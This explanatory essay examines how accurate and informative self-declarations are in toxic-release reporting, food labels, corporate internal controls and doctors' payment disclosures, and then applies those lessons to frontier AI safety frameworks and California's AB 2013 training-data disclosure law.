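# When self-declaration works: evidence from disclosure regulation and what it means for frontier AI safety frameworks

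## What self-declaration regimes are and why a declaration may tell nothing

Many laws leave it to companies and professionals to report on themselves. Chemical plants report their emissions, food manufacturers list their ingredients, and doctors disclose their payments from drug firms. Governments accept this because they could never afford to measure everything themselves. Those reporting may make themselves look better than they are. They may also make only true statements that give the reader no useful information, which is harder to spot.

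An American factory that uses enough benzene must file Form R with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by July 1 each year. On the form, it reports how many pounds of benzene it released to air, water and land in the previous calendar year. It files a separate form for every other listed chemical it handles in large enough amounts. EPA publishes the forms in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

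Suppose a buried pipe leaks 2,000 pounds of benzene. In a worked example in EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), 30% of the leak evaporates, so the factory reports 600 pounds released to air and 1,400 to land. In practice, the 30% will usually be the factory's own estimate. The statute behind the form, the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms*, allows "reasonable estimates" when monitoring data aren't readily available, and it requires no measurement beyond what other laws already require. The factory enters a code for the method behind each figure. It might have monitored continuously, compared what went into a process with what came out, or applied a published emission factor, which is a typical rate of release for a type of equipment. A senior manager then certifies, in federal wording reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release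 reporting form and instructions* (2024), that the amounts are "accurate based upon reasonable estimates using data available to the preparer".

Nobody outside the plant can easily redo this arithmetic. The plant's engineers know which pipes leak and how they arrived at the 30%, though sometimes even they don't know the true figure because nobody measured it. State officials, researchers and the people who live next door all rely on the plant's number, and the plant has reason to prefer a low one. Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan, in a paper in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), cite a survey in which over half of corporate leaders acknowledged that pressure from community activists had affected their companies' behavior. A smaller number on Form R should attract less of that pressure, and lowering an estimate costs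 less than installing new pollution controls. EPA can fine a plant that leaves out a major source or ignores monitoring data it already holds, but only if EPA finds out.

Form R is a self-declaration, meaning a statement that a party makes about its own conduct or product and that others rely on. Self-certification is a narrower case in which the party declares that it has met a stated standard, as when a manufacturer puts the CE mark on a kettle to declare that it meets European safety rules. Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish or file specified information about oneself. Form R falls under mandatory disclosure. It is not a self-certification, even though a manager signs it, because the TRI sets no limit on releases (other laws do that), and a plant can report a million pounds and still comply fully with the reporting duty. A declaration is informative if it is accurate and complete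 enough for readers to tell good performers from bad ones.

### Four fields

Researchers have studied self-declaration closely in four fields, including toxic chemical reporting under the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), which Congress created in 1986. A facility in a listed industry must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. The thresholds are lower for some persistent toxic chemicals. According to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*, more than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023. They managed 34.6 billion pounds of chemical waste and disposed of or released about a tenth of it.

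*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces American disclosure mandates back to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. A 1990 law added nutrition labeling. Food manufacturers supply the figures on their labels, and shoppers can rarely test them.

A 1934 law requires public companies to report to investors by filing unaudited accounts every quarter and audited accounts every year. Each company pays the outside auditor that checks its annual accounts.

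In a conflict-of-interest statement, a professional discloses a reason to doubt his own advice. A doctor names the drug company that paid him, or a stock analyst says that his employer is helping to sell the shares he recommends. The statement helps only if the listener knows how far to discount the advice, which is hard for a patient to judge.

### Unraveling

Disclosure may not require a law. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that under certain conditions sellers will volunteer what they know, including most of the bad news. Economists call this unraveling.

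Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but he may be vague. If he says the box holds at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that any vague statement allows, so the seller might as well give the number.

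The same logic applies when there are several sellers. Suppose five people are each selling a used bicycle, worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20. Each seller knows what his bicycle is worth and can prove it for free. Buyers know the five values but not which bicycle has which, so they offer the average for any bicycle whose seller keeps quiet.

| Bicycles whose sellers are still silent | What buyers offer for a silent seller's bicycle | Best seller in the group |
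|---|---|---|
| $100, $80, $60, $40, $20 | $60 | Proves $100 and leaves |
| $80, $60, $40, $20 | $50 | Proves $80 and leaves |
| $60, $40, $20 | $40 | Proves $60 and leaves |
| $40, $20 | $30 | Proves $40 and leaves |
| $20 | $20 | Has nothing to gain |

A seller discloses his bicycle's quality whenever it is worth more than the average bicycle among the sellers who stay silent. The best bicycle in a mixed group is always worth more than the group's average, so its seller discloses. This repeats until only the worst bicycle is left, and buyers can then infer its quality from the seller's silence. More surprisingly, Grossman found that this result doesn't require competition. It holds even for a monopolist who will never see his customers again, as long as they reason properly.

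This result mostly doesn't describe real markets. If it did, mandatory disclosure would be a waste of money. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind it and review many markets where sellers don't volunteer information. For instance, highly ranked hospitals advertise their rankings while average ones don't, and restaurants usually didn't display their hygiene reports until regulation required it.

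One assumption is that buyers can verify what sellers tell them. Grossman rules out lying from the start, because he wants to know what a disclosure law would add to a law against fraud. If sellers can lie and buyers can't check, all five sellers will claim $100. Buyers then learn nothing and go back to offering $60. Some statements are easy to check afterwards, such as the number of oranges in a box. Others can't be checked, as in Grossman's example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, since nobody can say what "best" means. The factory's benzene figure falls in between, because the pounds can be counted but often nobody counted them.

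Disclosure also has to be cheap. If proving a bicycle's worth costs $25, the process in the table stops at the third row. The owner of the $60 bicycle would keep $35 after paying for the proof, but he can get $40 by staying quiet. Three of the five bicycles now sell at the same price, though none of their sellers stayed quiet out of malice. EPA estimates that a TRI submission takes 22 to 36 hours, which is a small burden for a refinery but a larger one for a firm with a dozen employees.

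Some readers also don't notice silence, or notice it and infer nothing from it. Suppose buyers keep offering $60 for any bicycle that comes without proof, however many sellers have already disclosed. The $100 and $80 sellers still disclose, but the owners of the $40 and $20 bicycles keep quiet and collect $60 each, so the worst seller gets three times what his bicycle is worth. Of the three failures, this one seems the most damaging to voluntary schemes, because it protects the sellers whom buyers most need to hear from. Economists have since run experiments to test whether people do read silence as bad news.

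The seller may also not know the truth. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted his apples. If he might not have counted them, buyers can't tell whether he is silent because he doesn't know the number or because it is bad. A legal duty to disclose can make this worse by discouraging sellers from finding out. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found.

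The right remedy depends on which assumption has failed. A mandate forces silent sellers to disclose, but does not by itself stop them from lying. If sellers are silent only because disclosure is expensive, a mandate can cost society more than the information is worth, a result Dranove and Jin credit to the economist Boyan Jovanovic.

### Three questions to ask of any regime

We can judge a self-declaration regime by whether its declarations are accurate, whether they are complete, and whether they change anyone's behavior, including the declarer's. A plant manager who fixes a leak after seeing his plant's total for the first time has responded to the disclosure, even if no neighbor ever looks it up. A regime can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another, as the TRI illustrates.

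The rules themselves allow some inaccuracy. For most chemicals, a plant that releases less than 1,000 pounds may report a range instead of an estimate, and some public data tools then display the midpoint. A plant that released 11 pounds can truthfully report 11 to 499 pounds and appear in those tools with 250. For large releases, the estimates themselves are the bigger source of uncertainty.

The TRI's completeness depends on the reporting requirements Congress and EPA set. EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using TRI Data* (2019) compares the TRI with a wider EPA inventory of air pollution and finds that only 11% of the roughly 97,200 stationary sources in that inventory also reported to the TRI. But the missing sources tend to be small, and in an earlier comparison the TRI included 79% of the hazardous air pollutant releases in the wider inventory.

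A more serious gap is that the TRI counts pounds, and readers mostly care about harm. The chemicals vary widely in toxicity, and a pound in a sealed landfill is not a pound in the air. For 2013 the chemical manufacturer with the largest total releases in the country was a plant in Cantonment, Florida. EPA then left out the waste that went to hazardous-waste landfills and the most tightly regulated class of injection wells, where people are less likely to come into contact with it. The Florida plant dropped from 1st to 321st. Every figure on its forms could be correct, and a reader who ranked plants by total pounds would still have picked the wrong one to worry about. (Omission can be deliberate too. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, has a furnace salesman with a chart on which one particular model comes out cheapest to own. The chart may well be accurate, and the buyer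 should wonder about the charts he didn't bring.)

Whether the TRI changed anyone's behavior is the hardest of the three to settle. Reported releases fell by 54% over the 25 years to 2023, and by 2002 EPA was already calling the program "tremendously successful" because of such declines. Kraft, Abel and Stephan were less certain. Releases also fall when an industry shrinks, when regulators tighten other rules, or when the managers of a few very large plants change course for their own reasons. Companies also differ in how they estimate releases, so some of the fall could in principle come from changes in estimation methods. The national total can't separate these explanations. Doing so requires a comparison with plants that did not have to report, or with measurements made by someone other than the plants.

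Good information can also fail to produce good decisions. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants could delegate tasks to AI systems, many of them bad. One group saw full and truthful quality scores for every system. They avoided the bad systems, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. Hospital report cards had a different problem, because some hospitals and doctors responded to them by avoiding the sickest patients, according to research that Dranove and Jin review.

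### Frontier AI safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models now make similar declarations, called frontier AI safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Some laws now require the largest developers to publish one. The situation is much like that of Form R. The developer knows what its models can do and how thoroughly it tested them, while governments, customers and the public mostly have to take its word. The developer also benefits from a reassuring document, because it makes releasing a model on schedule easier.

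In part of a framework, the developer promises to run certain tests, and to add safeguards or hold a model back if the results cross some threshold. Form R has no real counterpart. It asks for some estimates of future quantities of waste, but the plant does not commit to meeting them. A promise about future conduct is neither accurate nor inaccurate on the day the company publishes it, but outsiders can ask whether it is specific enough for anyone to catch the company breaking it. A commitment to apply "appropriate" safeguards is too vague to check.

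The rest reports facts, such as which tests the developer ran, what they found, and which safeguards are in place. Much of this appears in the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model. It raises the same questions about accuracy and completeness as a factory's report does, and completeness may be the weaker point. Erlei and colleagues note that AI suppliers can highlight favorable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. A reader who sees only the tests that a developer chose to publish cannot know how many others it ran.

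## Testing whether declarations are true

To test a declaration, researchers compare it with a record that the declarer doesn't control. They might compare a factory's reported emissions with an air monitor's readings, or a doctor's conflict-of-interest statement with a drug company's list of the doctors it paid. The results are clearest when both records cover the same thing at the same time. In Gujarat, India, for example, researchers remeasured pollution that auditors had already reported. More often, researchers have to use a record collected for another purpose, so a mismatch can have an innocent explanation.

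EPA does much of its own checking without comparing declarations to outside records. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* (2026), its staff contact plants whose releases changed most since the previous year, plants with the largest releases, and plants that reported the same quantities two years running, among others. They also look for plants that report to other programs but not to the TRI. Most of these checks compare a plant's declaration with earlier ones or with other entries on its forms, so they work well for catching typing errors and sudden jumps. A medium-sized plant that reports 60% of its true releases every year could pass all of these checks.

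### Factory emissions and air monitors

American plants reported that their toxic emissions fell by 48% during the 1990s. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, asked whether the air had improved to match. They couldn't learn this from enforcement records. Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023), in *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, note that fewer than 2% of EPA's compliance cases in the year examined involved Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) reports, and that those cases often concerned plants that had filed nothing.

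De Marchi and Hamilton compared readings of 12 pollutants from more than 5,000 EPA air monitors with the emissions reported by plants within 50 km. Large drops in reported emissions did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings. The discrepancies were most serious for lead and nitric acid.

However, the air at a monitor contains emissions from more than one source. If a plant accounts for a fifth of the lead reaching a monitor and halves its emissions, the reading falls by only 10%, and a change in the wind can hide that. Using thousands of monitors removes much of this noise, though the plants may still have cut their emissions while another source of the same chemical grew. Comparing the reports with monitor readings can cast doubt on the reports as a group, but it can't show which plant's report is wrong.

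### Benford's law

De Marchi and Hamilton also used a test that looks only at the reported numbers. In many large collections of numbers, far more of them begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the share that should begin with each digit *d*:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

For *d* = 1 this comes to 30.1%, and for *d* = 9 to 4.6%. Low first digits are more common because quantities like emissions spread over a huge range and tend to differ by multiples. A plant's releases must double to get from 1,000 pounds to 2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so the numbers that start with 1 cover a wider proportional range.

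Here is an invented example with 1,000 emission reports.

| First digit | Reports expected under Benford's law | Reports in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 270 |
| 2 | 176 | 170 |
| 3 | 125 | 115 |
| 4 | 97 | 90 |
| 5 | 79 | 130 |
| 6 | 67 | 65 |
| 7 | 58 | 55 |
| 8 | 51 | 60 |
| 9 | 46 | 45 |

The share of 5s is 13.0%, compared with an expected 7.9%. After subtracting a small correction of 1/(2 × 1,000), this gap is about 5.9 times the standard error, which is √(0.079 × 0.921 / 1,000), or about 0.0085. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. A likely explanation is that engineers without measurements wrote down round guesses such as 500 or 5,000.

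In the real data, the reports for lead and nitric acid failed this test. De Marchi and Hamilton had reason to expect them to pass, because the test relied on monitor readings, and the first digits of those readings became steadily rarer from 1 to 9. They concluded that plants were probably not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

Benford's law can detect numbers that people made up or rounded, but not numbers that are all too low by the same proportion. Suppose every plant reports exactly half of its true releases. The reports that now begin with 1 are the ones whose true figures began with 2 or 3, and those made up 17.6% + 12.5% = 30.1% of the total. That is the share Benford's law predicts for 1, and the other digits also match their predicted shares. An industry that uses an emission factor half as large as it should be will therefore pass the test.

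It can also raise false alarms. When a plant legally reports a range, some data tools display 250, and these entries would show up as too many 2s.

For these reasons, a pass deserves less weight than a failure. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) applied the test to total releases from 7,684 sites in areas with declared flood disasters. The totals fit the law closely, and the paper concludes that the data show no widespread errors or manipulation. That conclusion is too strong, because uniform under-reporting would also have passed, and pooling all the chemicals could hide problems in a few of them, which is where de Marchi and Hamilton had found them.

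The test is more useful for following one chemical over time, since a change in the digits suggests that plants have changed how they produce their numbers. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied it to lead in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* and found that the reports became more accurate after a 2001 EPA rule.

### Errors in the other direction

A polluter's reporting mistakes can make it look worse, as they did for Boeing's plant in Portland, Oregon. The plant reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds to air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some forms of chromium cause cancer, and EPA assumes that these forms make up a fifth of an aircraft plant's chromium. When the news organization ProPublica mapped cancer risk from industrial air pollution in 2021, the plant looked like one of the worst sites in the country.

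The reporters then found a second record in Oregon, which requires plants to show the calculations behind their emissions and has state officials check them. For 2016, Boeing had told the state that it released 0.53 pounds of the dangerous form of chromium. In its federal report, the company had started counting the chromium in the materials it bought, without subtracting what stayed on the airplanes or what its filters caught. EPA had noticed the odd figures and asked about them. The plant answered that they were accurate, and EPA apparently didn't pursue the matter.

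ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that responded, 29% said they had found errors, many of them trivial, like a number in the wrong box. This is not an error rate for the TRI as a whole, because a search that starts with the highest reported risks will mostly find errors that are overstatements. ProPublica also acknowledges that companies are much more willing to correct overstatements of their pollution than understatements.

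The National Academies' *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* (1990) explains why purchase records usually can't be used to check such reports. An inspector would have to add up everything a plant bought, subtract what left in its products and waste, and assume that the rest escaped. One plant made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day. Even if its books balanced to within 1%, they would leave 50,000 pounds a day unexplained, while its actual emissions were about 191 pounds. At two other facilities, the same subtraction gave an impossible result, emissions of minus 189,000 pounds.

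The method works when most of what a plant buys ends up in the air. A lock maker that buys 30,000 pounds of cleaning solvent and ships out 2,000 pounds as waste has released about 28,000 pounds. Purchase records can also expose very large overestimates, because a plant can't release more of a chemical than it bought or made.

*Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) reviews several other checks on the TRI, which gave mixed results. An enforcement program in Minnesota found many companies that should have reported and hadn't, but they were mostly small polluters and barely changed the totals. An audit of plants with big changes in reported releases found that changes in operations and production explained over 90% of the reductions, so most of them were real. In the aluminum industry, however, researchers found systematic under-reporting.

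Currie and Schmieder's own results are a less direct test. They compared reported releases with birth records in large American counties from 1988 to 1999. In years when a county's plants reported more toxic releases, babies there tended to be born earlier and lighter. The link was stronger for chemicals known to harm development than for other chemicals, and stronger for leaks near the ground than for smokestack emissions, which travel farther. This pattern would be hard to explain if the TRI figures were mostly noise. But the figures could still all be too low, because reports that consistently understated releases by 40% would still rise and fall with actual releases.

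### Methane from the air

Methane is easier to check, because aircraft and satellites can now measure it over entire oil fields. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined 15 aerial campaigns over six US regions that produce 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas. Average emissions were about three times the government's estimates.

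MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, surveyed a larger area, flying a jet at 12 km over 12 oil and gas basins between June and October 2023. They estimated how much methane the basins must have been emitting to produce the concentrations they measured, then subtracted an estimate for other sources, such as landfills, coal mines and cattle. That left about 7.9 million metric tons a year from oil and gas, roughly five times EPA's figure for the same areas. The ratio ranged from 1.3 in the Barnett basin to 7.9 in the Greater Green River basin.

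EPA's figure is about five times too low for the areas in the study, but not for the country as a whole. EPA attributes 1.6 million tons to these areas and 6.1 million to the rest of the onshore industry in the lower 48 states, even though the areas in the study produce 70% of the oil and gas. Its national total of about 7.7 million tons is close to what the jet found in these areas alone, so it is too low unless the remaining 30% of production leaks almost nothing. Part of the problem is that EPA puts the emissions in the wrong places. MacKay and colleagues suggest that its emission factors may not suit every basin.

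Other reasons for caution are that each flight lasted only about two hours, in daylight, and that some basins got only one flight. EPA's figures were for 2020, but it is hard to see how a three-year difference could explain gaps this wide. Satellite data show a smaller gap worldwide. Inside Climate News' *MethaneSAT Releases First Global Assessment of Oil and Gas Climate Pollution* (2026) reports measurements from a satellite owned by an environmental nonprofit, covering 45 regions that account for half of the world's onshore production. Methane emissions were on average 50% above official estimates, and in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico they were four times the official figure.

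All of these studies test an official inventory, which depends partly on the government's assumptions, so a gap between the inventory and atmospheric measurements doesn't show that any company filed a false report. Two other comparisons come closer to testing what companies themselves declared.

In the first, reported in *Total organic carbon measurements reveal major gaps in petrochemical emissions reporting*, He, Ditto and colleagues (2024) flew over Canadian oil sands facilities and measured all the carbon-containing gases they gave off, apart from the usual greenhouse gases. The measured emissions exceeded the industry's reported values by between 1,900% and over 6,300%, making them at least 20 times as large. Most of the excess came from heavier compounds that evaporate slowly, which the reports did not count. Reporting had largely covered a limited list of lighter compounds, so a company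 could have measured everything on that list perfectly and still have left out most of its emissions.

The other example comes from New Mexico, where operators must report large leaks to the state. Two campaign groups, the Gas Leaks Project and Earthworks, counted 166 major methane leaks at 121 facilities between January 2025 and April 2026. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Satellite Detects 166 Major Methane Leaks at New Mexico Oil and Gas Ops* (2026), the groups found that operators had apparently reported few of them. This check depends on whether a report exists, so there is no need to argue about emission factors. But the groups must show that each leak was large enough to require a report and that they searched the right files.

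### Calories

Laboratories can test food labels more directly than anyone can test reported smokestack emissions. To check the calorie count, a technician dries a portion of the food, burns it in a sealed container and measures the heat released.

Lorien Urban and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Stated Energy Contents of Restaurant Foods* (2011), measured the calories in 269 items from 42 American restaurants. On average, a portion contained only 10 calories more than the restaurant stated, a difference that chance could easily explain. But nearly one in five items contained at least 100 calories more than stated.

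A health official who wants to know whether menus mislead the public as a whole can be reassured by an average error near zero. But a man who eats the same salad for lunch every day needs that salad's count to be accurate, so the spread of errors matters more to him. If a restaurant lists two dishes at 500 calories, and one has 300 and the other 700, its average error is zero even though each count is off by 200.

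Some variation is unavoidable because cooks don't pour the same amount of oil every time. To test whether this explained the largest excesses, the researchers tried to buy those items again and were able to get 13 of them. The first samples had averaged 289 calories above the stated figure, and the second averaged 258. If an unusually generous cook had caused the excess, most of it should have disappeared the second time. The stated figures for these dishes seem to have been wrong.

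Packaged food is made by machine, and its labels are more accurate. Reiner Jumpertz and colleagues, in *Food Label Accuracy of Common Snack Foods* (2013), tested 24 popular American snacks and found that the typical product had about 4% more calories than its label stated, while American rules allow up to 20%. The study was small and covered only snack foods, but the errors tended to favor the manufacturer.

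### Weak controls

A company's internal controls are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the managers of American public companies must state each year whether these controls work. They must also disclose any "material weakness", meaning a gap that could reasonably let a serious error through.

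When a company restates its accounts, it admits that figures it published earlier were wrong. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber used restatements to check what companies had said about their internal controls. Among companies whose errors had come from weak controls, only about a third had admitted to a weakness while the errors were happening, and the share fell over time. Large companies and companies that needed to raise money were less likely to admit one. Companies that had recently changed their managers or auditors were more likely to, perhaps because newcomers have less to defend.

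Rice and Weber could study only companies that restated their accounts, so their results don't show that companies hide two-thirds of all weaknesses. The sample leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it before any error got into their accounts, and including them would raise the share that disclose. It also leaves out companies whose errors nobody has discovered, and including those would probably lower the share. Hindsight is another problem, because a control that looks plainly inadequate after a restatement may have looked fine to a reasonable manager the year before. Some of the companies that didn't disclose concealed what they knew, while others hadn't looked very hard, and the public filings don't show which were which.

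### Payments to doctors

In 2007, settlements with the US Justice Department required five makers of artificial hips and knees to publish their payments to surgeons. *Accuracy of Conflict-of-Interest Disclosures Reported by Physicians* (Okike et al., 2009) compared these lists with surgeons' disclosures for a large orthopedic conference in 2008. The surgeons had disclosed 245 of 344 payments, or 71%. For payments directly related to the surgeon's presentation, the rate was 79%.

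The researchers also asked surgeons why they had left payments out. The most common answer, from 39%, was that the payment was unrelated to their talk. Another 14% said they had misunderstood the rules, and 11% said they had disclosed the payment but the conference program had omitted it by mistake. These figures shouldn't be taken at face value, because surgeons whose omissions had been found had a motive to give innocent explanations. But the organizers could check the last explanation, and it shows how a mismatch can arise through no fault of the surgeon.

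Researchers no longer need a settlement to do this kind of study, because since 2014 the US government has published Open Payments, a database in which drug and device companies must report their payments to doctors. In *Discrepancies in Self-Reported Financial Conflicts of Interest Disclosures by Physicians* (2021), Cameron Taheri and colleagues reviewed 40 studies that compared doctors' statements with such payment data. Most of the disclosures had discrepancies, although the rate varied widely between studies.

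Researchers can also use Open Payments to look for conflicts where nobody published a declaration. In *Undisclosed Financial Conflicts of Interest in DSM-5-TR* (2024), Lauren Davis and colleagues looked up the American doctors who had helped revise psychiatry's main diagnostic manual. Of the 92 doctors, 55 had received industry payments, totaling about $14 million.

Open Payments is itself a self-declaration, made by the companies. It is useful because a company has little reason to invent a payment and the doctor doesn't control the entry. But companies make mistakes. They can credit a payment to the wrong doctor, or list research money under the doctor who leads a trial when the hospital received it. Doctors can dispute an entry before it is published, but they aren't required to check it. Open Payments also includes items as small as a sandwich, while a journal may require authors to disclose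 only relevant payments from the last three years. A researcher who counts every unmatched payment as a failure to disclose will therefore overstate non-disclosure.

### Wrong numbers and missing ones

Across these fields, declarations are most accurate when they concern a quantity that somebody can measure cheaply. The laboratory tests of food found small average errors, though restaurants got many individual dishes wrong. Where companies estimate a quantity that they could measure but don't have to, as with many factory emissions, the errors are larger, and the estimates can be too high or too low.

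Declarations are less reliable when the declarer decides what counts. A surgeon judges whether a payment is relevant to his talk, and a manager judges whether a weakness is material. An outsider can disagree with these judgments but will struggle to prove them false. The judgments also tend to favor omission, since leaving something out is easier to defend than writing down a false number. In the oil sands, the omission was built into the reporting practice everyone used, and this produced the largest gap in any of these studies.

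A test can find omissions only if it starts from a source other than the declarations. Urban and colleagues picked dishes from menus and checked the stated calories, so they could find only wrong numbers. Okike and colleagues started with payments, and campaign groups in New Mexico started with leaks; both then looked for matching declarations. An inspector who takes a random sample of the forms on file can measure their accuracy but can't tell how many forms were never filed.

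None of these comparisons reveals intent by itself. When the declaration is a number, the direction of the errors gives some evidence. Careless restaurants should overstate calories about as often as they understate them, so the average error near zero fits carelessness better than deceit. Omissions give no such evidence, because the form looks the same whether a doctor forgot a payment or hid it.

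## Deciding what must be declared

As with the oil sands reports, the designer of a disclosure regime determines much of what readers will learn by deciding, before anyone fills in a form, whether to compel disclosure, what to ask for, which quantities are too small to matter, and who defines the terms.

### Compulsory or voluntary

Salad dressing is a good test case for unraveling, because a manufacturer can cheaply measure the fat in a dressing and print it on the bottle. Until the labeling law of 1990 took effect, American manufacturers could choose whether to disclose it. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket sales data from before and after the change.

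Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label and most of the fattier ones didn't. A shopper could therefore guess that an unlabeled dressing was fatty, so unraveling had at least begun. But the unlabeled dressings varied widely, and nothing on the bottles separated the fairly fatty ones from the worst. When the law forced them all to print the figure, the dressings with the most fat lost a significant amount of sales. That shouldn't have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst about every unlabeled bottle. (A general turn against fat in those years might explain part of the fall.)

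Sales data can't show what shoppers were thinking, so Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied the question in a laboratory. In each round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5 and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender could reveal the number to a second player, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. By the logic of the used bicycles, every sender with a 2 or better should reveal it, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

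The 324 participants played 45 rounds each. Senders revealed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. When the sender was silent, receivers who never learned the true numbers guessed about 2.25 on average. A sender holding a 2 therefore did slightly better by hiding it. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they thought receivers would guess, and their answers were about right on average.

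Receivers made mistakes of about the same size when the experimenters multiplied the payoffs by ten. Participants who switched randomly between the two roles still guessed too high as receivers, even though as senders they knew why someone might keep quiet. Telling players the true number after every round did help. The average guess after silence fell to 1.90, so senders no longer gained by hiding a 2, and by the last 15 rounds receivers had almost stopped guessing too high.

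So people can learn to distrust silence, but they need to find out quickly and repeatedly what was withheld. Someone who buys a house every fifteen years doesn't get that chance. Silence was also easier to notice in the laboratory than in a market, because receivers learned from the instructions that a blank screen meant the sender had chosen not to report, while a shopper may never notice that a label is missing.

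Publishing a rough independent rating to help readers can make voluntary disclosure work worse. In a similar experiment, *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) found that when the public signal was favorable, receivers read silence more generously and senders disclosed less. Receivers could end up knowing less than with no signal. The loss was largest when the signal was moderately accurate, because people believed it even though it was a poor substitute for the facts the sender withheld.

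Among disclosure mandates, economists have argued longest about those for company accounts. George Stigler, in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), compared new shares sold in the 1920s with new shares sold after the Second World War, when federal disclosure rules applied. Relative to the market, buyers of the later shares did little better than buyers of the earlier ones. George Benston, in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973), noted that about 60% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange already published their sales before a 1934 law made the rest do so. He compared the share prices of the two groups and found no benefit from the law. If they were right, the mandate cost companies money and gave investors little useful information.

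Both men were working with awkward comparisons, because the 1930s law covered every listed company at once and the economy was in turmoil. A 1964 law allowed a cleaner comparison by extending the same requirements to large companies whose shares traded over the counter (through dealers, not on an exchange). *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) found that the most affected companies gained about 3.5% more than market movements would predict in the weeks around their announcements that they had begun to comply. Between the law's proposal and its entry into force, they outperformed similar listed companies by between 11.5% and 22.1%.

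The 3.5% is the more convincing of these figures, since much else can happen to a company over many months. Investors evidently valued the information at more than it cost the companies to produce. But these companies were large, and Dranove and Jin describe a later case in which smaller companies left an over-the-counter market because they couldn't afford to meet similar requirements. The case for a mandate is strongest when those declaring are large and their readers rarely find out what was left out.

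A mandate can also remove information if it restricts what companies may add. The 1990 labeling law led to a ban on health claims for any food above a certain fat content. Cooking oil is pure fat, so every brand was over the limit, including the canola and olive oils that makers had been advertising as better for the heart. Nearly all cooking oils already had nutrition labels, so the ban was the main change in this market.

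In *The Importance of Nutrition Labeling and Health Claim Regulation on Product Choice*, Mathios followed sales in 20 New York supermarkets. After the ban took effect in May 1993, shoppers moved toward oils with more saturated fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. The bottles still listed the amount of saturated fat, but shoppers seem to have relied on advertising to tell them why it mattered. Mathios had no comparison group of stores without the ban, and he didn't measure whether people used less oil overall, as supporters of the ban had hoped they would. Even so, a designer who standardizes the facts should be cautious about banning true explanations of them.

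### Starting from the reader's question

Once disclosure is compulsory, the designer has to choose what to ask for, and can easily ask for something related to the problem that doesn't answer anyone's question. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the specification gap. Its main example is AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to post information about their training data. Supporters hoped the law would protect privacy and copyright and help people choose between products. The table lists some questions people might have and the least disclosure that would answer each, according to Shen and colleagues.

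| What someone wants to find out | Least disclosure that would answer it | Does AB 2013 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do the training data contain any personal information? | A description from the developer | Yes |
| Do they contain information about me? | A way to search the data | No |
| Do they contain my book? | A way to search the data | No |
| Do they represent the people the system will be used on? | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
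| Do they contain the questions later used to test the system? | A way to search the data | No |

The law does require developers to answer the first question, but the answer is nearly always yes. Developers train their largest models on as much of the internet as they can get, so their truthful answers don't help a customer choose between them. A privacy-conscious customer would learn more from a question that developers answer differently, such as how they remove personal details before training.

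The last row matters for safety testing because, if a model saw the test questions during training, a good score may show only that it memorized the answers. A developer could describe its training data at length, and outsiders still couldn't tell whether it included the test questions.

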